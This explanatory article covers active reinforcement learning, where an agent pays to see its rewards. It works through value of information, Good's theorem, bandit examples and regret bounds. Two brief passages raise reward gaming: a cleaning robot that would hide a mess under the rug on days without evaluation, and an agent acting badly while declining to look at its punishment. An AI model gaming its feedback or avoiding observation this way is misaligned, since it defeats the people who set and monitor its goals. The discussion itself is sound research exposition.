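# Agents that pay to see their true reward: incentives to seek or avoid reward feedback in reinforcement learning

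## Rewards that count even when the agent does not see them

Active reinforcement learning is a machine learning problem in which a program earns a reward for every action but learns the reward's size only if it pays a fee. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial of two cheap treatments, where having a team of doctors evaluate whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 for each additional patient. After 200 patients, the treatments' average evaluations differ only slightly, and the question is whether to continue the trial.

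At some point another evaluation is not worth its £5,000 fee. That point depends partly on how many patients will still receive one treatment or the other. The standard mathematics of such trials leaves out the fee and bases the decision to keep experimenting only on the estimated difference between the treatments. Patients are still treated after the evaluations stop. A patient whom no doctor evaluates still recovers or doesn't, and anyone running the trial for the patients' benefit has to count that outcome along with the recorded ones.

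### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts on an environment and learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each time step, the agent observes a state, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole run, and the agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return.

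*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) in the usual way, as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, so that distant rewards weigh less and an endless sum stays finite. Schulze and Evans instead add up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps. In both versions the agent begins without knowing the transition function or the reward function.

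The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. There is only one state, and the agent picks one of K "arms" in every round. Each arm gives a random reward from its own fixed distribution, whose average the agent does not know. In the medical trial, the two treatments are the arms and a patient's outcome is the reward. In an ordinary bandit, the agent sees the reward from every arm it pulls, and nothing is deducted for seeing it.

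A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, and updates it with each observation. Schulze and Evans give the agent in their bandit experiments a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior over each arm's chance of paying out. The agent therefore expects an untried arm to pay out half the time. Observing one success raises this estimate to 0.75, and observing one failure instead lowers it to 0.25.

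### The formal problem

Active reinforcement learning (ARL) adds one number to an MDP, the query cost c > 0, which the agent pays each time it sees a reward. The agent knows c from the start. At each time step t, it chooses a pair (iₜ, aₜ), where aₜ is an ordinary action and iₜ is 1 if the agent queries the reward for that action and 0 if it does not. The environment produces a reward rₜ and a next state whether or not the agent queries.

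If the agent queries, it sees rₜ, and the step adds rₜ − c to its total. If it does not query, it receives the symbol ⊥ instead. Schulze and Evans define the belief update so that ⊥ changes nothing, whereas seeing a reward of zero would lead a Bayesian agent to revise its beliefs. The agent with the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior that pulls an arm and gets ⊥ still expects that arm to give a reward half the time.

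The agent still sees the next state for free and pays only to see the reward. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Reinforcement Learning* that it can therefore learn which actions lead to which states without paying for any queries.

What the agent must maximise is the true return:

True return = Σ (rₜ − iₜ·c), summed over every time step.

The total includes the reward from every step, but the query cost only from steps where iₜ is 1. Schulze and Evans stress this point, noting that an agent that does something bad without querying "will not be *knowingly* punished", though the punishment still counts toward the total.

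A different sum is easy to confuse with this one. The seen return adds up only the rewards the agent observed and then subtracts the query costs:

Seen return = Σ iₜ·(rₜ − c), summed over every time step.

The gap between the agent's total reward and the total it observes is the sum of all the rewards returned as ⊥. This gap can be very large and can reverse the ranking of two policies. One example is a two-armed bandit with ten rounds and a query cost of 0.5, where one arm always gives a reward of 0.2 and the other always gives 0.8.

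| Behaviour over ten rounds | True return | Seen return |
|---|---|---|
| Query each arm once, then pull the better arm eight times without querying | 6.4 | 0 |
| Pull the better arm and query it every time | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Pull the worse arm every time and never query | 2.0 | 0 |

The first agent sensibly queries twice, then acts without querying. By seen return, it does no better than the third agent, which learns nothing and spends ten rounds on the wrong arm. The second agent scores highest, although it loses 5.0 to queries and stops learning from them early on. An agent built to maximise seen return would query whenever it expected a reward above c and never when it expected less, regardless of whether it would learn anything.

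Why should the hidden rewards count at all? Because the reward describes what the designers want done, and they want it done whether or not anyone reports the score. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) has a homely case: a human supervisor gives the rewards, then leaves the room. The agent gets no more numbers, yet the task is the same as before, since the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. (That paper and the one by Parisi and colleagues work in a more general setting, where a separate process called a monitor decides which rewards show up. ARL is the special case in which the agent only has to ask.)

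For bandits, Krueger and colleagues write the same objective as a loss to minimize, called regret. It is the sum, over n rounds, of the best arm's average reward minus the reward the agent got, plus c if the agent queried in that round. The baseline is an agent that always pulls the best arm and never queries. No learner can count on matching it, since that would require knowing in advance which arm is best. Here too, each round's reward counts whether or not the agent saw it.

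### Where the problem came from, and what it leaves out

David Krueger, Jan Leike, Owain Evans and John Salvatier presented the problem at a workshop on interactive learning machines at the 2016 NeurIPS conference, one of the main conferences in machine learning. They put the paper on the preprint server arXiv only in 2020, which is why the follow-up by Schulze and Evans carries the earlier date. (The name is older than the problem. Epshteyn, Vogel and DeJong had published a paper called *Active Reinforcement Learning* in 2008, but theirs concerns an agent that decides which transitions to learn about.)

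People understand the goals of tasks such as driving through a busy city or holding a conversation in terms like "safety" and "enjoyment", which nobody knows how to write as a formula that a program could use from the start. A human can instead watch the agent and score its actions as they happen. This spares the human from scoring every conceivable action, but it is still slow and expensive. Evans (2017), in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, discussed this method alongside coding the reward by hand and having the agent learn from demonstrations. He presented ARL as a way to reduce the burden of live scoring by letting the agent select which of its actions the human labels.

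Krueger and colleagues name two simplifications. The first is that rewards arrive without delay. A human scorer would therefore have to be on call at every moment, which is a burden even when the agent makes no query. They suggest that a query cost that varies with the situation, perhaps set by the human on the spot, could address this. A varying cost would not help when the agent acts much faster than a person can judge, because the person could not answer instantly. Knox and Stone's older TAMER framework (2009) does model the delays and noise in a human teacher's responses, but it typically treats the teacher's signal as a judgment of an action's long-run value rather than its reward.

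The second simplification is that the agent can query only the action it is taking now, not a past action or one it is considering. To find out what a distant state is worth, it has to go there as well as pay for the query. Krueger and colleagues think the restriction is natural when the human can see things that are missing from the agent's description of the state, since the human then has to judge the real situation as it unfolds. If the description leaves out nothing important, the restriction is harder to justify, because a human could judge a described case just as well. ReQueST (DeepMind, 2019) works this way. A user scores each step of hypothetical behaviour, a neural network learns to predict the scores, and an agent that plans with those predictions is deployed only once the user is satisfied with them. The restriction matters a good deal for safety, because an ARL agent can learn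 that an action is terrible only by taking it and paying to see the result.

The definition also assumes that a query returns the true reward, though this assumption is not on their list. The agent can decline to look, but it cannot change the number it would have seen.

### Neighbouring problems

Several lines of research sound similar, so readers can easily apply conclusions from one to another where they do not hold.

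ARL is named by analogy with active learning, in which a program chooses the data points it wants a human to label so that it can train an accurate classifier from few labels. An ARL agent tries to maximize reward, so an accurate model of the reward function is useful to it only as far as it leads to better actions. For example, every game of chess passes through the starting position exactly once. If that position carried a reward, a program designed to build an accurate model would have reason to give up reward to learn its value. An ARL agent would not, because no choice of moves could avoid the position or visit it twice. Schulze and Evans make the same distinction between their work and that of Sadigh and others (2017), whose agent picks actions that are informative about the reward function itself.

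Much of the research on rewards that are slow or difficult to evaluate does aim to learn a good model of them, and the agent does not pay to see them. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Metni and colleagues, 2022) addresses problems such as molecular design, where evaluating a single molecule can take seconds to minutes of processor time. The method first trains a neural network to predict the result, and the agent learns from the predictions. From time to time, the training program picks a few of the states the agent has visited, computes their true values and uses them to improve the network. This can save a great deal of computing time. But the agent has no query action and its return includes no fee, so it never chooses whether to see its true reward.

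Learning from human judgments also differs in that there may be no number to reveal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot movement without access to the reward function. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment, a saving made by the method's designers rather than the agents. In ARL, each action already has a numerical reward, and the agent itself decides whether seeing it is worth the penalty for asking.

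*Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that pays to see the state. Its motivating example is a doctor deciding whether to order a costly laboratory test for a suspicious skin blemish. The agent receives its reward at every step but sees the next state only if it pays, and otherwise acts on an estimate. An agent that skips a measurement is therefore unsure of its state but knows its reward, the reverse of an ARL agent that skips a query. Because the agent sees every reward, its true return and seen return are always equal.

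Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, study a mixed case in which each action has its own probability of revealing the state. Only when the state is revealed does the agent see the total reward since the last observation, and it isn't shown the individual rewards. An ARL agent never receives such a total for the rewards it declined to query.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016, the same year as the workshop paper, contains the proposal closest to ARL. In this proposal, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of time steps or episodes (an episode is one complete run of the task), but its performance still depends on the reward from all of them, which is the central feature of ARL. The proposal covers a random version, in which chance decides which rewards are visible,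 and an active one, in which the agent requests them. In one of the paper's toy examples, an agent playing an Atari game has to pause the game to see its score, which is very close to a query cost.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, though, focuses mostly on making use of the episodes without a visible reward, which a crude method would throw away. A cleaning robot whose real reward is a detailed human evaluation might learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the evaluation fairly well, and later that checking for visible dirt is even easier and predicts it well enough. The paper suggests that such an agent would have a reason not to hide a mess under the rug, since hiding it breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward. This argument holds only if unseen rewards count, because an agent that cared only about the scores it saw would lose nothing by hiding a mess well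 on a day without an evaluation.

The proposal also doesn't specify how much reward one request is worth, only that the agent should be economical with both requests and training time. Without this exchange rate, there is no correct point at which to stop asking, so somebody has to choose a budget. The query cost c provides the rate, so the doctors' question about the next £5,000 can be answered, at least in principle.

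## What one look at the reward is worth

Whether the doctors in the medical trial should evaluate one more patient depends on what the result could change. If they would give later patients the same treatment whatever they found, the £5,000 would be wasted. If a bad result would make them switch treatments, the evaluation is worth the chance of that result, times the benefit of switching per patient, times the number of patients still to come. Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information.

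### Sample information and perfect information

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the amount by which an agent expects to do better if it sees an observation before acting. For a bandit, write V(b, n) for the highest true return the agent can expect from n more rounds when it holds the beliefs b. A query in the current round turns b into updated beliefs b′, and the agent then has n − 1 rounds in which to use them:

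EVSI = E[V(b′, n − 1)] − V(b, n − 1).

E is the average over the rewards the agent might see, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each. V covers everything the agent might do later, including any further queries.

Krueger and colleagues say the optimal rule is to query if the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is larger than c, the fee for seeing the reward. This is exactly right when the agent was going to take the action anyway. But if the agent has to pull a worse-looking arm to learn about it, the EVSI must be larger than c plus the expected reward the agent gives up in that round.

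The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from learning the truth about every arm at once. For a bandit, it is n times the difference between the average reward the agent could expect if it knew which arm was best and the average reward of the arm that looks best now. No series of queries can be worth more than this, so the EVPI is a quick check on whether querying could be worthwhile. *Learning to select computations* (2017), a paper on programs that decide how long to think before acting, pairs this upper bound with a lower bound, the value one step of thinking would have if the program had to act immediately afterwards. The lower bound is easy to compute but often far too low.

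### Good's theorem

If c were zero, an agent could look at every reward and never expect to lose by it. The proof is short. Let a* be the option with the highest expected utility on the agent's present beliefs. Suppose the agent makes an observation first, which has several possible results e, and then takes whichever option is best given the result. Whatever e turns out to be, a* is still on the menu, so the option it takes is at least as good as a* given e. Averaging over the results gives

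Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ Σₑ P(e) · E[U(a*) | e] = E[U(a*)].

The left side is the expected utility of looking before choosing, and the right side is that of choosing now. The final step holds because a Bayesian's present expectation equals the average of the expectations it might have after the observation. Looking is strictly better unless a* is still among the best options after every possible result, in which case the two sides are equal.

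Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare looking before choosing to a government setting tax rates. If the government picks the best regime for each State separately, total income is at least as high as under any single regime for the whole country. They also point out that looking is better only in expectation, since a tip on a horse can be wrong, and an arm that usually fails may happen to succeed while the agent is watching.

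The statistician I. J. Good published the proof in 1967 in "On the Principle of Total Evidence". He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything they know to one based only on, say, who the jockey is. Frank Ramsey's note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, written in the 1920s but not published until 1990, already contained a version of the result. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces another to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Her argument concerns a series of bets on a repeated event, which is closer to a bandit problem than Good's single choice is.

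The proof relies on five premises, several of which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, makes explicit:

1. The agent maximises expected utility. Good used L. J. Savage's version of the theory, in which the agent does not treat its own choice as evidence about the state of the world.
2. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and knows beforehand that it will. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to observations that make a possibility more probable without making it certain.
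3. The utility of an outcome does not depend on what the agent has observed.
4. The agent makes its later choice by its present aims. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst option available. Such a person would gain nothing from information.
5. The observation is free and changes nothing else. Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs, along with money. For the second half of the premise, Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure.

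Ahmed and Salow argue that some of these premises can fail, and so does Schwarz in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. In active reinforcement learning, premise 3 and the second half of premise 5 hold by definition, because the true return counts a reward equally whether or not the agent sees it, and a query doesn't change the reward. A Bayesian agent that keeps its aims therefore has only two reasons to decline a query: the fee, and any reward it would have to give up to look.

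### Example A: one look is enough

Suppose a bandit has two arms. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent knows this. The unknown arm gives the same reward every time, either 1 (with probability 0.4) or 0 (with probability 0.6). Its expected reward is 0.4, so without further information the agent should pull the safe arm in all n rounds. Alternatively, the agent can pull the unknown arm once, query the reward, and then stay with the better arm.

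| Plan | Unknown arm pays 1 | Unknown arm pays 0 | Expected true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull the safe arm | 0.5n | 0.5n | 0.5n |
| Query the unknown arm once, then choose | n − c | 0.5(n − 1) − c | 0.7n − 0.3 − c |

Over n rounds, the net gain from the query is 0.2n − 0.3 − c. With ten rounds, the gain is positive if c is below 1.7. With one round, it is negative even if the query is free, because there is no later round in which to use the answer.

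The same figure comes from the rule. Knowing the truth is worth 0.2 per round, since the agent can then expect 0.7 instead of 0.5, and it can use the knowledge in n − 1 rounds. That makes the EVSI 0.2(n − 1), or 1.8 when n is 10. Against it stand the fee and the 0.1 the agent expects to lose in the first round by pulling an arm worth 0.4 when it could have had 0.5. (This looks as if it contradicts Good's theorem when n is 1, but pulling the worse arm is a cost, so the look isn't free.)

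An ordinary bandit agent often tries an arm it thinks is worse, because it will see the reward. Here, an agent that pulled the unknown arm without querying would lose the 0.1 and learn nothing. Krueger and colleagues note that an agent in this kind of bandit should explore an arm it believes to be worse only if it also queries the reward.

### Example B: one look is worthless and three are not

Example A is easy because a single query reveals everything about the unknown arm. In a harder version, the unknown arm gives a reward of 1 (a success) or 0 (a failure) at random, with a fixed chance of success that the agent doesn't know. The agent's prior for this chance is Beta(1, 3), so it expects a success one time in four. After seeing s successes and f failures, its estimate is (1 + s)/(4 + s + f). The safe arm still gives 0.5.

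One success raises the estimate to 2/5, which is still below the safe arm's 0.5. The agent would keep pulling the safe arm whether it saw a success or a failure, so a single look followed by a final choice is worth zero, however many rounds remain. Two successes raise the estimate to 3/6, which only ties the safe arm. Three raise it to 4/7, and the agent should then switch. The probability of three successes in a row is 1/4 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 0.05.

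Consider the plan of querying the unknown arm until it fails and then returning to the safe arm for good. If the arm succeeds three times, the agent stays with it and stops querying. At c = 0.5, the plan has these expected costs:

| Look | Chance of getting this far | Expected fee | Expected reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
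| Total | | 0.675 | 0.275 |

Together these come to 0.95. In return, the agent has a 0.05 chance of moving to an arm that it expects to yield 4/7 − 1/2 = 1/14 more in each later round, an average gain of 1/280 per round. The plan therefore breaks even when 266 rounds remain after the three trials.

A better plan would break even sooner, for instance by continuing to query after the third success to catch an arm that had just been lucky. But perfect information about this arm is worth only 1/64 per round, and the first look costs 0.75, including the reward given up, so no plan can recover even that first cost within 48 rounds. Looking becomes worthwhile somewhere between 48 rounds and the earlier plan's break-even point, but an agent that considers only the next look will never discover this.

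Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, study the same mistake in programs that run simulations before choosing a move. Their "myopic" rule assumes the program can run at most one more simulation. They prove that whenever this rule continues simulating, the optimal policy does too, but the rule often stops too early. In their experiment with 25 options, its performance levelled off because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

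Economists call this pattern the nonconcavity of the value of information. The first unit of information may be worth nothing, whereas the first unit of most goods is worth the most. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* discusses the best-known version, from a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz. They showed in a fairly general model that a very small amount of information has no marginal value, so useful information must have increasing returns over some range. In example B, committing in advance to one or two looks gains nothing per later round, three looks gain 1/280, four gain no more than three, and five gain 1/168.

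How general this is depends on how one measures information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that one natural measure makes the value of information concave everywhere, while another almost never does. An agent that pays to see its rewards can't choose the measure, because it buys observations one at a time for c each.

The pattern also affects how an agent should spread its queries. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, by Frazier and Powell (2010), shows that when there are many identical options and a limited number of measurements, it is often better to ignore some options completely than to measure all of them equally. Concentrating the measurements on a few options could change the agent's choice when spreading the same number across all of them might not.

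### Why the agent queries first and then stops

In a bandit, an optimal agent does all of its querying at the start. Krueger and colleagues explain that if the agent doesn't query, it enters the next round with the same information but has fewer rounds left to use anything new it learns. The value of a query can therefore only have fallen, so if a query wasn't worth c before, it isn't now.

Good's theorem also explains why an agent should not expect to gain by delaying its queries. If a plan begins with an unqueried pull and queries later, the agent can move that pull to the very end and do everything else one round earlier, with the same queries and fees. It then chooses the unqueried pull after seeing the query results, so it can expect to do at least as well. In example A with ten rounds and c = 0.5, querying at once gains 1.2, and waiting one round reduces the gain to 1.0. The argument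 assumes that the fee and the arms stay the same throughout.

The length of the querying phase depends heavily on the prior. Schulze and Evans tested their agents on a bandit with two unknown arms and a query cost of 0.5. With their Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a single success raises an arm's estimate to 0.75, and after a failure the agent can switch to the other arm, whose expected reward is still 0.5. One look therefore gains an average of 0.125 per later round. The agent gives up no reward beyond the query cost, which it recovers within four more rounds. In example B, which has the same query cost, the three-look plan needed 266 more rounds.

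These values apply only if the agent uses what it learns. Schulze and Evans found that in short runs, querying was the right choice only if the agent made no mistakes afterward, and most possible futures that begin with a query go badly. An agent that expects to act carelessly later has less reason to query now.

The agent also cannot fix the number of queries in advance, because when it should stop depends on what it sees. Hay and colleagues give the example of choosing between a known option worth 1/2 and an option whose success probability is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. Only the number of successes minus the number of failures matters. If the penalty for each look is small enough, the optimal policy is to keep looking while that difference is −1, 0 or 1. In an unlucky run, the difference can stay in that range for any number of looks.

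Hay and colleagues prove, though, that an optimal policy takes at most EVPI/c looks on average, since otherwise its expected cost would exceed the value of perfect information. The same reasoning applies to a bandit with paid rewards. In example A, with ten rounds and c = 0.5, the EVPI is 2, so the limit is four looks, but the agent needs only one.

### Why no score for each arm will do

In ordinary bandits with independent arms and a discount factor, the agent can follow the best policy by computing a number for each arm from that arm's history alone and always pulling the arm with the highest number. This is the Gittins index theorem, from 1979.

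Nothing like this works when the agent has to pay for information. Hay and colleagues have an example with three options and one final choice between them. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and the third has a known value. Looking at either of the first two costs 0.2 and reveals its value exactly. The best expected results, after subtracting the fees, are as follows:

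| Known value of the third option | Choose without looking | Look at the first option first | Look at the second option first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.0125 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.1375 | 1.20 |

Changing only the third option reverses the order. When the third option is worth 0, bad news about the second is not much use on its own, because 0.25 is still better than 0. When the third option is worth 1, the same bad news lets the agent gain 0.75 by switching to it. A score based only on an arm's own history cannot reflect this effect of the other options.

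Krueger and colleagues cite the example to rule out index strategies for bandits with a query cost. In these bandits, the agent also has to pull an arm to look at it, but the resulting loss is small when there are enough rounds. With n rounds and a fee of 0.2n, the same reversal appears once n is large. Computing the exact optimum requires considering the beliefs about all arms together. For K arms with rewards of 0 or 1, the number of possible situations grows like n to the power 2K, so practical methods have to estimate the value of a query.

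### Rewards that cannot change a decision

So far the agent has had only one state. When it can move between states, the value of a look at the reward depends as much on which state the agent is in as on how uncertain it is. Every policy collects the rewards of unavoidable states, such as the starting position in chess.

*Late Fork*, an environment in Schulze and Evans's paper, is a single path that divides at the end. The agent has one available action in each state until the fork, where it has two. It knows where the actions lead but not what rewards they give. The true return of either route is the sum of the rewards along the path plus the reward for the action at the fork. The rewards along the path are the same for both routes, so knowing them can't change the agent's choice, however high or low they are, and querying them only loses c. At the fork, the agent faces an ordinary two-armed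 bandit problem.

*Early Fork* rearranges the same elements so that the path divides in the first state and each branch then has its own series of rewards. Each reward now counts toward only one route, so all of them are relevant to the choice. Schulze and Evans conclude that the agent should query everywhere. The total query cost may be too high, however. When a branch has many steps, the reward at one step may be too small to change the comparison by itself, so a query is valuable only as one of several, as in example B.

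Krueger and colleagues had earlier built a similar environment, the "long-Y", which has a length of ten and a fork near the end. Only the two rightmost states are worth querying. They tested several methods on it for 4,096 episodes with query costs of 1 and 10. The methods that estimated the value of each reward separately did better than those that queried every state equally often, because they did not query the unavoidable states, but in a plain chain of states they queried too much and did worse. On a three-state Late Fork, the probability that Schulze and Evans's agent would query was, as expected, zero at the unavoidable actions and rose at the fork, episode after episode.

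That alternation also shows that the rule for bandits does not apply here unchanged. A bandit agent that declines a query has no reason to make one in the next round, but an agent on Late Fork declines at each step along the path and then queries at the fork, because the answer can affect its choice there.

The claim that observing an unavoidable reward is worthless holds only under two conditions. First, every policy must visit the state equally often, since an agent that could choose to stay there longer would want to know the state's reward. Second, the reward must carry no information about other rewards. Krueger and colleagues mention that an agent can exploit statistical connections between rewards. If the reward on the path were a good guide to the reward on the left branch, it might be well worth observing. This could not happen in their experiments because the agent's prior treated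 the rewards as independent.

### Learning the map before buying rewards

An agent can know that a state is unavoidable only if it knows where its actions lead, which it can learn without querying the reward. Krueger and colleagues point out that an optimal agent sometimes learns about the transitions before querying any rewards, so that it can choose its queries better.

Suppose each episode starts with a choice between two doors, and the agent has gone through the left one into a room with an unknown reward. The agent thinks the right door leads to the same room with probability p. If it does, the agent can't avoid the reward, and a query would be wasted. The agent could query now, or leave the reward unseen and try the right door in the next episode.

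If the doors do lead to the same room, waiting saves the agent the fee c. If they don't, the agent starts getting the benefit of knowing the reward, v per episode, about one episode later. Waiting is better, roughly, when p·c is greater than (1 − p)·v. With p = 0.5, c = 1.5 and the v of 0.2 per round from example A, the two sides are 0.75 and 0.1. Waiting will often be better, because an agent that considers paying c at all usually needs many episodes to earn it back, so it loses only a small part of c by waiting one episode.

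## How much slower learning becomes when every look costs

In example B, the agent needed hundreds of rounds to earn back the cost of a few looks, even though it began with a fair idea of how often the unknown arm would succeed. Many learners have no prior that good, so researchers also study the worst case, which is the largest regret the learner could have after n rounds, whatever the arms' average rewards are. The growth rate of this regret matters most. If it grows more slowly than n, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero, and the agent ends up doing about as well as one that knew the best arm from the start.

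Over n rounds, worst-case regret grows like √n for an ordinary bandit and like n^(2/3) for one with a query cost. For a million rounds, √n is 1,000 and n^(2/3) is 10,000.

### When feedback need not reveal the payoff

Partial monitoring is the general theory of repeated decisions in which the signal an agent sees after each action may or may not reveal the payoff. In an ordinary bandit, the signal is the payoff. Krueger and colleagues fit bandits with a query cost into this theory by treating each arm as two actions, one with a query and one without. K arms become 2K actions, and the K actions without a query return no information about the payoff.

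When there are two possible outcomes, every partial monitoring problem falls into one of four classes:

| Class | Worst-case regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One action is best whatever happens |
| Easy | n^(1/2) | Ordinary bandit |
| Hard | n^(2/3) | Bandit with a query cost |
| Hopeless | n | Bandit whose rewards nobody can ever see |

In an easy problem, the agent can compare the best actions by playing actions that might be best, whereas in a hard one it has to play an action it knows is worse. Every query is a worse action of this kind, because pulling the same arm without querying always gives c more.

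The four classes come from work on adversarial problems, where outcomes can follow any sequence. Krueger and colleagues' problem is still in the hard class, even though they make the seemingly easier assumption that each arm's distribution is fixed.

### Where the two-thirds power comes from

Suppose the agent makes N queries and then commits to the arm that looks best. The queries cost cN. The average of N random rewards typically misses the true average by about 1/√N, so the agent may commit to an arm that is worse than the best one by about that much. Over n rounds, this adds up to n/√N:

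Regret ≈ cN + n/√N.

More queries raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest where c = n/(2N^(3/2)), which gives

N = (n/2c)^(2/3) and regret ≈ 1.9 · c^(1/3) · n^(2/3).

With a million rounds and c = 1, the agent should make about 6,300 queries. It pays about 6,300 in fees and loses about 12,600 in reward, for a total near 19,000. This is only a rough estimate because the calculation leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of arms.

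To halve its regret per round, the agent needs eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many in an ordinary bandit. If the fee c rises eightfold, the regret only doubles, because the agent makes a quarter as many queries.

### Nearly equal arms at full price

Let Δ be the gap between the average rewards of two arms. Telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² looks. In an ordinary bandit, each pull of the worse arm loses Δ in reward, so the comparison loses about 1/Δ in total. With a query cost, every look subtracts c from the agent's reward, however similar the arms are, so the comparison loses about c/Δ². Krueger and colleagues call this the fundamental difference between the two problems.

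The agent could instead skip the comparison and pick an arm, which loses at most nΔ. For a million rounds and c = 1, the options compare as follows:

| Gap Δ | Looks needed | Reward lost while comparing | Query fees | Loss from the wrong arm in every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

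The worst gap between arms is the one where comparing them loses as much as picking the wrong one. In the ordinary bandit, that gap is 0.001, and either choice loses about 1,000. With the query cost, the gap is (c/n)^(1/3), which is 0.01 here, and either choice loses about 10,000. An agent that pays to see its rewards should not try to distinguish arms that differ by 0.001.

### A lower bound and three algorithms

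The older theory of partial monitoring treats the query cost c as a constant, so it gives the growth in n but not in c. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, study the same bandit with a query cost as Krueger and colleagues, with an agent that knows n. They proved a lower bound of order c^(1/3)·n^(2/3). One motivating case is moderating short-lived messages, where a program must act immediately and only a paid person can judge whether it acted correctly.

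The proof uses k coins that pay 1 for heads. One lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2, where ε = (c/n)^(1/3), and the rest are fair. After N observed flips, the probability of anything the agent might do is within ε√N of what it would be if every coin were fair. An agent that makes far fewer than (n/c)^(2/3) queries therefore behaves almost as if there were no good coin, and usually misses it. An agent that makes that many queries pays c^(1/3)·n^(2/3) in fees. In both cases, the regret is on the order of c^(1/3)·n^(2/3).

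The constants are small, though. With ten coins, c = 1 and a million rounds, the proof guarantees a regret of only about 570. With six coins or fewer, it guarantees nothing as written.

Their simplest algorithm, Fixed-N, starts from an ordinary bandit algorithm whose regret after N rounds is at most K√N, where K is now a constant and not the number of arms. Fixed-N queries every reward for the first (Kn/2c)^(2/3) rounds and none afterwards. This number comes from the informal derivation with K included, and it gives regret of order c^(1/3)·K^(2/3)·n^(2/3). The proof assumes that the ordinary algorithm does no worse per round after the queries stop than it did on average before. Tucker and colleagues say this assumption holds for Thompson sampling and for UCB, which pulls the arm with the highest plausible average.

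Fixed-N makes the same number of queries whether the arms are nearly equal or far apart, and K can be large. With the settings used in the experiments, K is about 37 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. At c = 1, this gives roughly 3,200 queries, compared with about 290 from the informal formula.

Worth-it-Width uses the rewards it observes to keep a range of plausible averages for each arm. It stops querying when the ranges single out a best arm or when the largest plausible gap between arms falls below about 2·(c·log n/n)^(1/3). Below that threshold, the reward lost by picking the wrong arm is less than the query cost of identifying the best one. Tucker and colleagues also tested the algorithm without the second stopping condition. This version did about as well as the full algorithm when the arms were far apart and much worse when they were close, as the table of gaps would suggest.

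The third algorithm, Delta Max Regret, queries when seeing one more reward would lower an upper bound on the remaining regret by more than c. It has no proven rate. In tests with two arms, it did at least as well as Worth-it-Width. It also beat the mind-changing cost heuristic, an earlier rule by Krueger and colleagues, when the gap was large or the run was long, but the earlier rule did better on small gaps and short runs.

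Delta Max Regret can also query only where the context makes the reward informative. Tucker and colleagues tested this on records from Yahoo's front page, where the algorithm chose one of 20 articles to show each visitor. With query costs of 0.01 and 0.1, Delta Max Regret did as well as a regression model trained on all the data without query costs. Fixed-N did poorly because it queried too many rewards.

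### Looking at arms without pulling them

One possible explanation for the slow rate is the rule that the agent can look only at the arm it pulls. Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014) had already studied a problem without this rule in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*. In each round, the agent pulls one arm and can look at the rewards of any number of arms, at a cost of c each. The rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, and the regret compares the agent with the best single arm in hindsight.

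For k arms, their algorithm has a worst-case regret of order (c·k·ln k)^(1/3)·n^(2/3), plus a term that grows like √n. Their lower bounds show that only the logarithms could be improved. An ordinary bandit with arbitrarily changing rewards has a regret of about √n, so the fee is enough to explain the slower rate. An agent in this setting can't make all its queries at the start, because the rewards may change afterwards.

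This work grew out of label-efficient prediction, in which a forecaster follows the advice of experts and can check the right answer only a limited number of times. Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013) named their problem after it in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, where the agent can ask only some of the experts for advice in each round. Both problems set a budget instead of a price, so only the n/√N term of the derivation applies.

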